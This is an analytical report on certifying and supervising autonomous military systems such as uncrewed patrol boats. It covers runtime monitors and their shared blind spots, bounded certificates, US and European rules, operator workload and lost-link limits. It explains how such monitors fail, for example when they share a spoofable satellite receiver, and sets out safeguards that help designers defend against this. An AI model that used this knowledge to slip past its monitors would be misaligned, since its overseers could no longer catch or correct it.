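Aurora Flight Sciences, working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a programme for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tested control software that adapts to failures and changing conditions. In late 2025 it demonstrated the software on two uncrewed boats, 1.5 and 5 metres long, that had to hold position relative to each other. According to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Aurora Flight Sciences demonstrates AI control on USVs*, the boats spent 63 per cent of the time in the safe operating zone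 under manual control, 82 per cent with AI assistance and 94 per cent with the AI in charge. Recovery took 34 per cent less time with assistance and 61 per cent less with the AI in charge.

These results support adapting rather than stopping, although they come from a developer's tests of small boats. Even at 94 per cent, the boats spent 6 per cent of the time outside the safe zone, and a collision can happen in a moment. Adaptive control would therefore be safer if a separate monitor enforced fixed limits on it.

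### A second processor

The Defense Science Board proposed giving some of this work to a second on-board processor, separate from the one in control. It cited the US Navy's Aegis combat system, where an additional processor lets operators see the effect of a new function before it goes into the main system. On an uncrewed vehicle, a simulator could test each incoming series of commands and pass it on only if the predicted result obeyed a set of rules. This could block dangerous mistakes and help detect commands from an intruder.

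Such a check might have stopped the towed drone boat that reportedly received an inadvertent command in 2025, if the rules had banned throttle under tow and a sensor had detected the tow. It would probably have been less likely to prevent the 2003 shootdown of an F/A-18 by a Patriot battery that had tracked the jet as a missile. Firing at an incoming missile was within the rules, and a simulator given the same false track would have predicted a proper engagement.

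The second processor could also record the inputs and the sequence of decisions, as a flight recorder does. This could help investigators establish whether a boat failed to detect an obstacle or detected it and did not turn. The board's most drastic suggestion was that the simulator could erase key data and programs if it predicted that an enemy would compromise the machine. This would protect secrets, but an enemy who faked the signs of capture could make the boat disable itself.

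### Does the monitor share the same blind spots?

A monitor is of little use if it fails at the same moments as the software it monitors. Suppose the main software makes a dangerous error in 5 per cent of moments and the monitor misses a fifth of those errors, whatever their cause. Undetected errors then occur in 1 per cent of moments. But if half of the errors come from false satellite positions, and the monitor uses the same receiver and misses all of those, the share becomes

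2.5 + (0.2 × 2.5) = 3 per cent

Installing a second copy of the same software would not help. *GURU* reports that the nuclear industry's main concern about digital controls failing together is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and that the industry's established defence is to use different designs. Similarly, Ancel (2022) states that a run-time assurance monitor must be independent, and must be simpler and less likely to fail than the system it monitors.

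An independent monitor answers much of the objection for physical limits. A monitor that measures depth with an echo sounder works very differently from a neural network that steers by camera, so fog that misleads the camera should not affect the echo sounder. But the sensors must be independent too, because two separately written programs that rely on the same satellite receiver will both accept a false position from it.

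The objection is harder to answer for recognition. The boat has a simple backup for steering, which is to stop, but no simple, trusted program can tell a warship from a crane. If one existed, the complex program would be unnecessary. The boat can refuse to label a vessel, but only after something detects that the label may be wrong. Past performance is an incomplete guide to when labels will be wrong. *Managing Trustworthiness in Advanced Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that observing an AI system's behaviour can reveal its capabilities but not its limitations. A monitor trained on those observations would have the same gap.

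Designers can still limit the harm from errors that the monitor cannot detect. Even if the boat misidentifies every vessel in a harbour, a separate radar monitor can keep it fifty metres away from them, and a weapon lock can prevent it from firing without the officer's approval. Neither measure would reveal that the labels were wrong, and the officer may have only a wrong label on which to base her decision.

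## How should certification allow for conditions that nobody foresaw?

An officer can't count on a monitor to alert her when the patrol boat's labels are wrong, so somebody has to decide before the mission, as part of certification, where she may rely on them. But an authority signs a certificate for one version of the software and with one idea of the enemy, and both can change afterwards.

### A single certificate or a bounded one

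A pass-or-fail certificate applies a single decision to every condition. If the authority decides from the test results that the boat is good enough, the navy may use it anywhere for the rest of its service life. This works for an anchor chain, whose strength and surroundings stay much the same. For the boat, a single decision hides the poor results in the harbour, as an average success rate does.

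A bounded certificate permits stated functions in stated conditions. It has an expiry date, and events such as new software, a new enemy tactic or an unfamiliar kind of mission trigger an early review. Driving licences work partly like this, since they cover only some vehicles and lapse unless renewed.

The drafter of a certificate cannot list a condition that nobody foresaw, but can decide whether the boat may operate normally in unlisted conditions. If the certificate lists only forbidden conditions, the navy may use the boat in all others, including any that the drafter overlooked. A list of permitted conditions is safer because the boat must act cautiously in any condition not on it, for example by slowing down or calling for help, though it will sometimes do this in surroundings it could have handled.

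Even this default fails if the new condition looks like a familiar one. Floating kelp changes neither the wave height nor the number of vessels nearby, so a boat in kelp may meet every limit for open water. The certificate therefore needs limits on results as well as on conditions. For example, after an unexplained near miss, the boat should lose its permission to steer itself until somebody can explain what happened, even if it was within every listed limit at the time.

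### The 2016 life-cycle model

In 2016 the Defense Science Board described the life of an autonomous system as a loop. It begins with experiments and ideas about how to fight with the system, and continues through requirements, design, development, testing, training, operations and maintenance. It then returns to the start, so that what crews learn in service shapes the next requirements, software and tests. Modelling, simulation and red teaming continue at every stage. The board expected testers to miss some openings for attack before deployment.

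The board wanted operators of every rank to use test methods in routine training, so that exercises would also produce evidence. It also wanted designers to divide software into modules, separating core functions that change slowly from functions that change faster. Engineers could then replace one module without repeating every test of the whole system.

The loop describes activities but includes no decision to withdraw a boat's permission to sail, so a navy could carry out every activity and still use a boat on the basis of outdated evidence. A bounded certificate adds points at which that permission ends.

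### A sample certificate for the patrol boat

All the figures below are invented. The certificate covers one version of the software and expires after six months.

| Condition | Permitted functions | Evidence | What ends the permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water: waves under 1.5 metres, fewer than ten vessels within a mile | Steer itself; suggest labels for vessels | 299 passages without a failure; simulation checked at sea | A limit passed; satellite position and radar disagree by 100 metres; an unexplained near miss |
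| Harbour | Stop to avoid a collision; the officer steers by radio | 40 passages steering itself, with six failures | Radio delay above one second |
| Lost navigation signal in open water | Steer by radar and compass at half speed | 100 trials with the receiver off, no failures | 15 minutes without a reliable position; land within a mile |
| Jammed link in open water | Finish the current leg, then wait at a place chosen before the mission | 100 trials under jamming, no failures; one red-team exercise | One hour without contact; a vessel within 200 metres |
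| Anything else | Slow down, keep clear of vessels, try to alert the officer | Tests of the simple backup controller | The officer takes over, or the boat returns to a listed condition |

The time limits reflect what the evidence can support. Without a navigation signal, a one-knot current could carry the boat about 460 metres off course in 15 minutes. That is tolerable a mile from land, but an hour's drift would not be. Those permissions should also be short because a hundred trials without a failure are weaker evidence than 299.

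An enemy who jams satellite navigation may well jam the radio too. The rows for these two failures each allow the boat to keep steering, but the trials removed only one signal at a time, so they don't show that the boat can manage without both. Until testers have tried the combination, it belongs under "anything else". It is likely to be common in war, so the navy should probably test it before adding any other row.

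Every entry in the last column must be something the boat or the officer can detect. For example, the entry should be "the satellite position disagrees with the radar", which software can check, rather than "a spoofed navigation signal".

The exact limits of the operating envelope matter less than what happens near them. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) suggest adding a safety margin around the expected envelope or warning the operator at its edge. They concede that a system may have difficulty detecting the edge, and that how to validate such an envelope is an open research question. To keep a boat from repeatedly switching in and out of steering itself at a limit, the rules might withdraw its permission when there are ten vessels and restore it only when there are fewer than seven.

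How soon the certificate should expire depends on how quickly its evidence loses value. Suppose that each month there is a 10 per cent chance that an enemy introduces a trick that invalidates the evidence about recognising vessels, and that nobody notices. The chance that the evidence still holds after m months is

0.9^m

If the evidence for a function has a 10 per cent chance of ceasing to hold each month, the chance that it still holds is 81 per cent after two months, 53 per cent after six and 28 per cent after a year. For the rule that keeps the boat clear of obstacles, the monthly chance might be only 1 per cent, and the evidence would still have an 89 per cent chance of holding after a year. A single expiry date is therefore too late for some functions or needlessly early for others.

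An expiry date also catches changes that set off no other review, such as the gradual shrinking of the boat's "normal" distance.

### Assurance cases

When something changes, the authority needs to know which permissions the change affects. An assurance case can help because it links each claim to its evidence and to the assumptions behind that evidence. For steering in open water, the main claim would be that the boat steers acceptably within the limits in the first row. It might rest on four narrower claims.

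| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The boat detects other vessels in time | Radar trials | Nobody is jamming the radar |
| It keeps clear of them | 299 passages | The steering software is the version tested |
| It notices when it passes a limit | Trials of the monitor | The monitor doesn't share the steering software's faults |
| The officer can take over | Exercises with ordinary crews | Each officer supervises one boat |

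Suppose developers retrain the software that labels vessels. If the boat keeps its distance by radar alone, all four assumptions still hold, so only the permission to suggest labels needs new tests. Suppose instead that the navy gives each officer six boats. The software is unchanged, but the last assumption is now false, so the permission to steer is in doubt. A rule that reopened certificates only after software updates would not cover this change.

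Tracing a change in this way requires good records. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a Pentagon instruction, in effect since 8 September 2026, requires teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. A person must also review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* adds that the instruction connects operational evaluations to the automated pipelines that build and release software. These evaluations could provide new evidence with each release, but a pipeline that runs only when the software changes won't detect a new enemy tactic.

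An assurance case can also give false confidence. The people who write it often want the system approved, and if none of them thought of kelp, the case will not include an assumption about it. An independent reviewer can look for missing assumptions before the boat sails. Once the boat is in use, a near miss that no listed assumption explains suggests that one is missing.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

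American rules for weapons already include much of what a bounded certificate would contain. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires realistic tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries" who take practicable countermeasures. Its definition of failure covers broken parts and coding errors as well as jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations.

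The weapon must also complete each engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Jamming may block that input, leaving only the option of ending the engagement.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. They must also review a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version. Only the algorithms are part of the software, so an unaltered weapon can need a new review if the enemy is expected to use substantially different countermeasures.

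Testers must also test changes made after fielding to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features, and must identify any new operating states, meaning new combinations of settings and conditions in the system. Before fielding, the reviewers must verify that someone is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use that could contribute to failures.

The directive sets no expiry date for an approval and does not define "substantially". If an enemy gradually improves its decoys, a new review happens only when somebody notices and judges the difference large enough. An expiry date would force that judgement even if nobody had raised the question.

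The directive addresses variation within a mission mainly through limits on each engagement and controls that give operators clear feedback about the system's status. It does not expressly require a weapon to estimate how trustworthy it is in current conditions. A display could meet the feedback requirement by correctly showing the mode and the selected target, even while fog was making the recognition software unreliable.

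The directive has wide exemptions. It does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not govern an unarmed patrol boat, even though such a boat could hit a ferry. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review, and neither do some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed or uncrewed vehicles against equipment such as missiles and drones. A Patriot battery protecting a base from missiles would probably be exempt from the review, though the testing rules would still apply to it. The kind of weapon with the best-documented record of shooting down friendly aircraft may therefore not get the senior review.

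Which weapons need the review also depends on the Pentagon's definitions, which Tan (2026) argues should be updated in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review, and the directive sets no time limit on the waiver.

Outsiders can't easily tell how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, cites the Congressional Research Service, which reported in 2019 that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review created in 2012. When the group asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems. Perhaps no weapon needed the review, or some went through it in secret.

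The directive may soon change. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. That deadline fell in September, and it is unclear whether the directive has already been revised.

### Britain and the European Defence Agency

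Britain's rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training card produced with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, summarises three of the publication's requirements: staff who work with AI must have suitable qualifications and experience, designs must be transparent enough for operators to predict what a system will do, and assessment must continue throughout a system's life.

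The card relates these requirements to a 2018 paper by Heather Roff and David Danks. They argued that people can trust a simple tool because it behaves consistently, but that to trust a system that adapts, they need a deeper understanding of how it makes decisions. Continuous assessment suits such systems better than a single test, though assessment over years differs from a check during a mission. As the card describes them, the British rules deal with variation during use mostly by preparing the operator to recognise it.

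The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) comes closest to the problem the operator faces, though it is an advisory group's work and not a set of rules. An annex describes an imaginary soldier whose drone can steer itself into a target after losing its radio link. Its software can't tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones because both sides use similar equipment, so she keeps the autonomous mode off while flying over her own troops. She sees enemy armoured vehicles moving fast through dust, which might confuse the software. But a colleague has just lost his drone's signal on the final approach, so she switches the mode on. Her video cuts out several hundred metres from the target, and the drone hits it.

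She is in effect applying a bounded certificate from memory. The autonomous mode is off near friendly forces and on beyond them, and nobody has told her whether she may still use it in dust. The working group suggests that her display should estimate the drone's chance of tracking and hitting a target in the current conditions. It also wants commanders to settle the rules of engagement and recovery actions beforehand, because nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost. It adds that newer versions of the software may behave differently, so operators need training to update their expectations. The proposals are sensible, but the annex reports no test of them, and an estimate of the drone's chances would be prone to the same errors as any other confidence figure.

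European engineers do not expect certification to keep pace with software soon. Sofia and colleagues describe a "lifecycle paradox", in which armed forces buy vehicles over decades but have to change their software in days or hours. They propose a demonstration, between 2027 and 2029, of incremental certification, which would approve a system in steps as it changes. The European Union has set up a €115 million fund through which it aims to award grants within four months and get new technology to armed forces within one to three years. Some equipment could therefore arrive before incremental certification is available.

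### Fewer testers and faster approval in the United States

Directive 3000.09 gives much of the work after fielding to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office independently oversees the testing of American weapons in realistic conditions. The office decides what data programmes must collect in service and sets standards for testing later changes. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut by roughly half. The directive relies on this office to order retesting, and it now has fewer people to notice when a weapon needs it. The tests themselves will not necessarily get worse, since the armed services run most of them.

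In June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces to adopt AI faster, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. The Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April to envision systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. If the armed services build such systems, more weapons may need the senior review.

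The clearest change in approval came on 28 September, when Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons and sensors. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the Pentagon's announcement, says that officials must now treat delay as an operational risk. They are to give interim, conditional or time-bound approvals when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. If they refuse a request, they must send written reasons to the counter-drone task force. If they do not act within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office.

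A bounded certificate consists of interim, conditional and time-bound approvals, so the memorandum improves on a single pass or fail by allowing them. However, ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that an interim approval lets operators use a system while officials complete the longer-term documentation. That is reasonable if only paperwork is missing, but if evidence about bad weather or jamming is missing, the approval needs to exclude those conditions until officials have that evidence.

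The memorandum also requires officials to reuse other organisations' test results, and forbids the services to repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This avoids waste, but a move to new surroundings can be a material change. The Bumblebee drone, for example, had trouble with targets against trees, so good results from a desert base would not justify using it beside a forest. The rule permits another safety review in that case only if an official recognises the different background as a new risk. Some details of the memorandum may have changed, because Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

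Two days after signing it, Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the project will try out a buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported new deadlines for this work. A Senate bill would create a similar command with authority over its own operational tests. Testers inside the command would probably learn more quickly what its crews need, but they would work for the organisation that wants the weapons.

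### Does slow approval cost lives?

A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). The argument is sound in principle, because a defence cannot protect anyone while it awaits approval. For example, if the Air Force had approved automatic ground collision avoidance only after May 2016, the F-16 whose pilot lost consciousness over Arizona would probably have hit the ground.

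The Defense Science Board made a similar case from experience in Iraq and Afghanistan, where unexpected threats such as improvised bombs led the Pentagon to buy equipment quickly. In some of the better projects, developers and users worked together from the start, and feedback from the field helped as the enemy changed its methods. The board argued that the time from concept to first fielding should be the main measure of performance.

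Steckler, a former Army aviation officer whose study for the Carnegie Endowment appeared in August 2026, adds that the armed forces could be too late if they wait for a major war. They would have to redesign doctrine, training and supply to use autonomous drones fully, and a war might not leave them time.

None of this shows how many people have died because of slow approval, or how much of the delay comes from testing. Steckler identifies eight bottlenecks, including military culture, a weak industrial base and reliance on Chinese components. Cutting tests would not remove any of those. Two of the four barriers in Hegseth's memorandum, legal review and permission to use radio frequencies, also have little to do with whether a weapon works. Officials could speed up both without losing any evidence about the weapon's performance.

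The argument against fast approval is that it moves testing into combat, as happened when the services rushed prototypes to Iraq and Afghanistan. Although combat can reveal enemy behavior that no test range fully reproduces, it is a poor place to learn about rare failures. Crews are busy, the enemy may learn of a weakness before the developers do, and recorders may not be working, as Riggs says was the case in the Patriot battalion in 2003.

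Patriot is the strongest evidence for this side, but tests had already revealed the misclassification and developers did not fully correct it, so more tests would not have helped if nobody acted on the results. A bounded certificate could have helped by forbidding automatic fire in airspace full of friendly aircraft until developers fixed the software, but only if commanders had obeyed it under missile attack.

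Steckler takes a position between the two, recommending that testing and oversight be modernised instead of eliminated. He wants the Pentagon to invest in red teams and test environments and to set clear minimum requirements. He warns that severely cutting its capacity for testing could endanger soldiers and discourage them from using AI. If he is right that it would discourage them, skipping tests could slow adoption, because crews who see a weapon fail may leave it switched off. His conclusion draws on interviews and professional experience, not on a comparison of fast and slow programmes.

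A rough calculation shows why neither side can be right everywhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that a base faces ten drone attacks a month. Its defences stop 60 per cent of them, a new interceptor would raise that to 80 per cent, and each drone that gets through kills 0.2 people on average. A delay of six months then costs

6 × 10 × 0.20 × 0.2 = 2.4 lives

If the interceptor enters service at once and wrongly destroys r friendly aircraft a month, each with two people aboard, it kills 12r people over the six months. Early use therefore saves lives on balance if r is below 0.2, or one aircraft every five months. At a base that faces only one attack a month, the delay leads to 0.24 deaths, so r has to be below 0.02. By the 3/n rule, testers would need 15 months of operation without a wrongful shootdown, or one month at 15 similar bases, to rule out a rate of 0.2 a month. Ruling out a rate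 of 0.02 would take ten times as long.

The calculation favours testing by assuming that six months of tests would prevent every wrongful shootdown. Even so, a commander at the first base could reasonably accept the interceptor on fairly weak evidence. A commander at the second would need much stronger evidence and have less reason to hurry. An authority could approve the interceptor for the first base for three months, require the crew to record every engagement, and withhold approval from the second base until it had seen the records. The authority would have to be willing to let the approval lapse if the records were missing or bad, even if attacks continued and the crew asked to keep the weapon.

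## How can people supervise when contact or time is short?

A base commander can approve a crew's use of an interceptor for three months without deciding who authorises each shot when a drone is seconds away, or what the weapon may do if the crew loses contact with it. Someone has to settle both questions before an attack, because there will be no time during one.

### Three forms of supervision

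A person supervising in the loop must approve each action the machine proposes before it acts. When supervision is on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A person can also supervise by setting limits before launch, such as where a boat may go and for how long. One mission may combine all three. The officer might approve each label the patrol boat gives a vessel, watch how the boat steers, and set the limits of its patrol area before it leaves.

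If a supervisor is slow to respond, a boat that needs her approval waits and may miss its chance, while one that acts unless she objects goes ahead even if she would have stopped it. Limits set before launch apply without her input, but she can't correct them once the boat is out of contact.

A figure in the Defense Science Board's 2016 study shows that a supervisor on the loop can extend what the machine may do as well as restrict it.

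| Action | Supervisor in the loop | Supervisor on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Within the design limits | Confirms it | Steps in only if needed |
| Outside the design limits | Denies it | Can allow it |
| Outside the intended context | Denies it | Can allow it, to use an opportunity |

Suppose the patrol boat is not allowed to steer itself in waves above 1.5 metres, and its camera picks up a life raft in rougher water. An officer on the loop could stop the boat from going or let it exceed its limit. Letting it go may be right, but the boat hasn't been tested beyond that limit, so she would be relying on a few seconds' judgement instead of months of trials. Her permission is worth most when she has information the boat lacks, such as a nearby ship's report of the sea state. If she has only the boat's own display, she can't judge the risk any better than the boat's software can.

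The board offered the figure to illustrate how a team's options might expand, so it is a design idea rather than a finding. The board also specified that, in both columns, only people may change the mission parameters or the rules of engagement.

### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive the number from two times. Neglect time, N, is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time, I, is how long a person needs to deal with it. Each robot then takes up this share of her attention:

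I / (N + I)

She has only one whole attention to divide, so the largest number of robots she can handle is

(N + I) / I = N / I + 1

If the patrol boat can go nine minutes without attention and then needs one minute, it takes up a tenth of the officer's time, and she can supervise ten boats. In fog and heavy traffic, it might go only two minutes and then need two minutes of attention, because she has to work out what is around it. It then takes up half her time, and she can supervise only two boats.

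If a navy gave one officer ten boats to supervise on a clear day, it would have a serious problem in fog. Giving each boat two minutes of attention in turn would take her 20 minutes. Each boat would run acceptably for those two minutes and the next two, then stay below standard for the remaining 16. One officer could therefore keep only two boats up to standard, so ten boats would need five officers.

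She can be overloaded even if only one boat enters the fog. The other nine still need 0.9 of her time and the tenth needs 0.5, a total of 1.4. To handle one boat in trouble, she should start with no more than six.

Olsen and Goodrich use a simple example to explain why neglect time changes. A robot crosses ground with trees and rocks and stops at each obstacle, so it needs help sooner where obstacles are denser. Slowing the robot down lengthens its neglect time, but the job also takes longer. More autonomy doesn't always help either, since instructions for a more capable robot may take longer to write.

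Neglect time also depends on the supervisor. Someone who distrusts a robot steps in sooner, so the measured time is shorter even if the robot is no worse. The 2025 dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* argues that older models are too optimistic partly because they mix the robot's ability with the supervisor's behaviour.

### Waiting and overload

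The formula assumes that the officer attends to each boat the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time a vehicle spends waiting, W, either because she is busy with another one or because she hasn't noticed the problem:

N / (I + W) + 1

With nine minutes of neglect, one of interaction and an average wait of two, the limit falls from ten boats to four.

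They measured these waits with 12 people, most of them officers or officer trainees, who each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Failure to notice a problem caused the most waiting, an average of 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for dealing with the aircraft and 35 seconds for queues. Including the waits lowered predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much the software helped.

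The 36 per cent drop came in the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired weapons unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. The worst-performing aid was software that predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes. People became absorbed in tidying the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the result is a good reason not to use the simple formula to staff a mission.

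*GURU* reports a larger number from field trials in OFFSET, a DARPA programme, where one person supervised 100 robots of various kinds, though the measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that standard, the officer should supervise seven boats in clear conditions, and only three if she must be able to handle one in fog.

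Operators' spare capacity may also help on ordinary days, though an inspector looking for savings could easily mistake it for waste. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence in a simulation that operators may be more effective below their maximum load.

### When the link is lost

Olsen and Goodrich treat a communications delay as a kind of neglect, and a lost link can be thought of the same way. If the boat can go nine minutes without attention (its neglect time) and jamming lasts 30 minutes, it spends 21 minutes below standard. In fog, where its neglect time is two minutes, it spends 28. Adding officers ashore doesn't help, because none of them can reach the boat. Switching to an easier task, such as waiting at a place chosen beforehand, can help because it lengthens the neglect time.

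DARPA has shown that more ambitious delegation is possible. According to *GURU*, one commander in DARPA's CODE programme supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or satellite positioning. The commander sets the goal and the limits, and the aircraft handle movement and coordination. The trials do not show how often such a team would fail against an enemy.

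What an officer should delegate depends largely on whether she can undo a mistake. While the link is down, she can reasonably let the boat steer, avoid collisions, record what its camera sees and save its labels for her to check later. If it labels a trawler wrongly, she can correct the record. There is a stronger case against letting it fire a missile, because she can't recall the missile after the link returns.

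Self-protection is harder to classify. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, Turkey's delegate listed it with navigation among functions that a machine performs within parameters a person authorised beforehand, according to a UN transcript. But the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 was also acting in self-defence. Self-protection could mean letting a boat decide by itself to turn away from an approaching vessel or to fire at it, so the officer should authorise specific actions instead of "self-protection" in general.

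### How limits bound the harm

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that after activating an autonomous weapon, a person may not know precisely what it will hit, or when and where. If the link to the weapon is also down, the limits set before launch are the only supervision left. Each limit reduces a different risk, and conditions can undermine each in a different way.

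| Limit | What it prevents | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Attacks in places the commander has not considered | A false satellite position |
| Duration | Attacks after the commander's information is out of date | Conditions that change sooner than expected |
| Target type | Attacks on anything that doesn't match the description | Fog, decoys or a poor recogniser |
| Number | Repeated mistakes | A single mistake that kills many people |

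Some invented figures show how the limits work together. A weapon watches an area that five harmless vessels enter each hour, and it mistakes 1 per cent of them for targets in clear weather and 20 per cent in fog. If e is the error rate and n the number of harmless vessels, and the errors are independent, then

chance of at least one mistake = 1 − (1 − e)^n

Over two hours, ten harmless vessels enter. The chance of a mistake is about 10 per cent in clear weather and 89 per cent in fog. A limit of one attack prevents a second mistake but does not reduce the chance of the first. Reducing the duration to 24 minutes, so that only two vessels enter, lowers the chance in fog to 36 per cent. Halving the area might halve the number of vessels, unless the remaining half contains the shipping lane.

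A commander who sets limits to suit the clear weather at launch therefore accepts far more risk than she intended if fog arrives after the link fails. She could set them for the worst conditions likely before the weapon returns, but the weapon would then be less useful on most days. She could instead set its permission to attack to end when visibility falls below a stated distance. This would keep the weapon more useful, but it relies on an instrument that can measure visibility.

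Limiting the number of attacks requires the least information about the surroundings, because the weapon only has to count its own attacks. This makes it the most dependable of the four limits, but also the crudest.

### When approval becomes routine

Keeping a person in the loop doesn't guarantee that she examines each decision. Richard and colleagues describe an imaginary headquarters where software continually reassigns tasks as the condition of its units changes. The software's speed, not the number of staff, determines how many recommendations each officer receives, so officers have the least time for each one when the fighting is most intense. They argue that as approval becomes a habit, the software in effect makes the decisions.

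Their paper combines experimental findings from earlier research with predictions about a kind of system that nobody has measured in this respect.

| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| People who only monitor a system notice its failures later | Measured in earlier human-factors research |
| More automation improves routine work but makes recovery from failures worse | Measured in earlier research |
| The time available strongly predicts how well a remote supervisor takes over | Measured in earlier research |
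| Officers using agentic command systems will approve recommendations by habit | Argued from the research and an imaginary scenario |
| Near-universal approval hands the decision to the software | Argued |

Richard and colleagues say they identify the problem of supervision but do not assess it, because doing so would require experiments with people. Their prediction is plausible, and automation bias gives another reason to expect it, but the paper does not show how often officers approve bad recommendations.

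A high approval rate can be correct, so the last point in the table also needs a qualification. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 980 are right, and the officer approves all the right ones. If she rejects all 20 wrong ones, her approval rate is 98 per cent. If she rejects half of them, it is 99 per cent, and if she rejects none, it is 100 per cent. These rates are so close that a commander would learn little from them. A better test would be to plant 40 wrong recommendations in an exercise and count how many the officer rejects.

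Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for operators accepting unusually many or unusually few of a system's recommendations. In their imaginary airport, a controller who cannot understand the software's advice in time may start to ignore all of it or follow it without understanding. A sudden change in acceptance would alert a commander to either problem, but she would still need to find out whether the advice or the controller had changed.

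### What records should contain

People reviewing a mission afterward can't prevent the first mistake, but they can change the limits before the next launch. The permanent record that the Defense Science Board wanted machines to keep also has to include what the supervisor's screen showed, which mode the machine was in, when the request reached her, how long she had to decide and what she decided. Richard and colleagues would add her reasons for rejecting a recommendation.

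Without these details, investigators may judge an officer using information they learned only afterwards, as Hawley thought the Army board did in the 2003 F/A-18 case. A recording of that officer's display would have been fairer evidence of what he had a chance to notice.

The record should also keep observations separate from conclusions. Richard and colleagues describe an imaginary system that carries its inferences from one watch to the next without marking them as inferences. An officer or investigator who reads "enemy boat in the bay" can't tell whether a camera picked up the boat an hour ago or the software inferred that it should be there.

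When the link is lost, the only copy of the record may be on a boat that sinks or is captured. The boat could send a short summary whenever it briefly regains contact, reporting any use of force first. A copy of the officer's orders and the limits she set should always be kept ashore.

### "Meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Governments and campaigners disagree about what the law should require of supervisors. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told UN negotiators in March that meaningful responsibility and accountability require "meaningful human control" over weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

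"Control" suggests that a person can still affect what the weapon does, or at least knows well enough what it will do. "Judgment" can be complete before launch, and "appropriate" allows the amount required to vary with the weapon and the situation. If a commander thinks carefully, sends a weapon on a two-hour mission and then loses contact with it, she has exercised judgment, but it is debatable whether she has control.

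UN negotiators have tried to use both "judgment" and "control". A draft from their expert group, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September 2026 the wording was "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the earlier version, according to a United Nations transcript, but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that people exercise the control. Turkey said for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The two countries could therefore support the same wording but expect different things from a commander.

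On 5 September, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A conference in November gave the experts two more years to develop an international instrument but left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. The talks work by consensus, so one country can block a decision.

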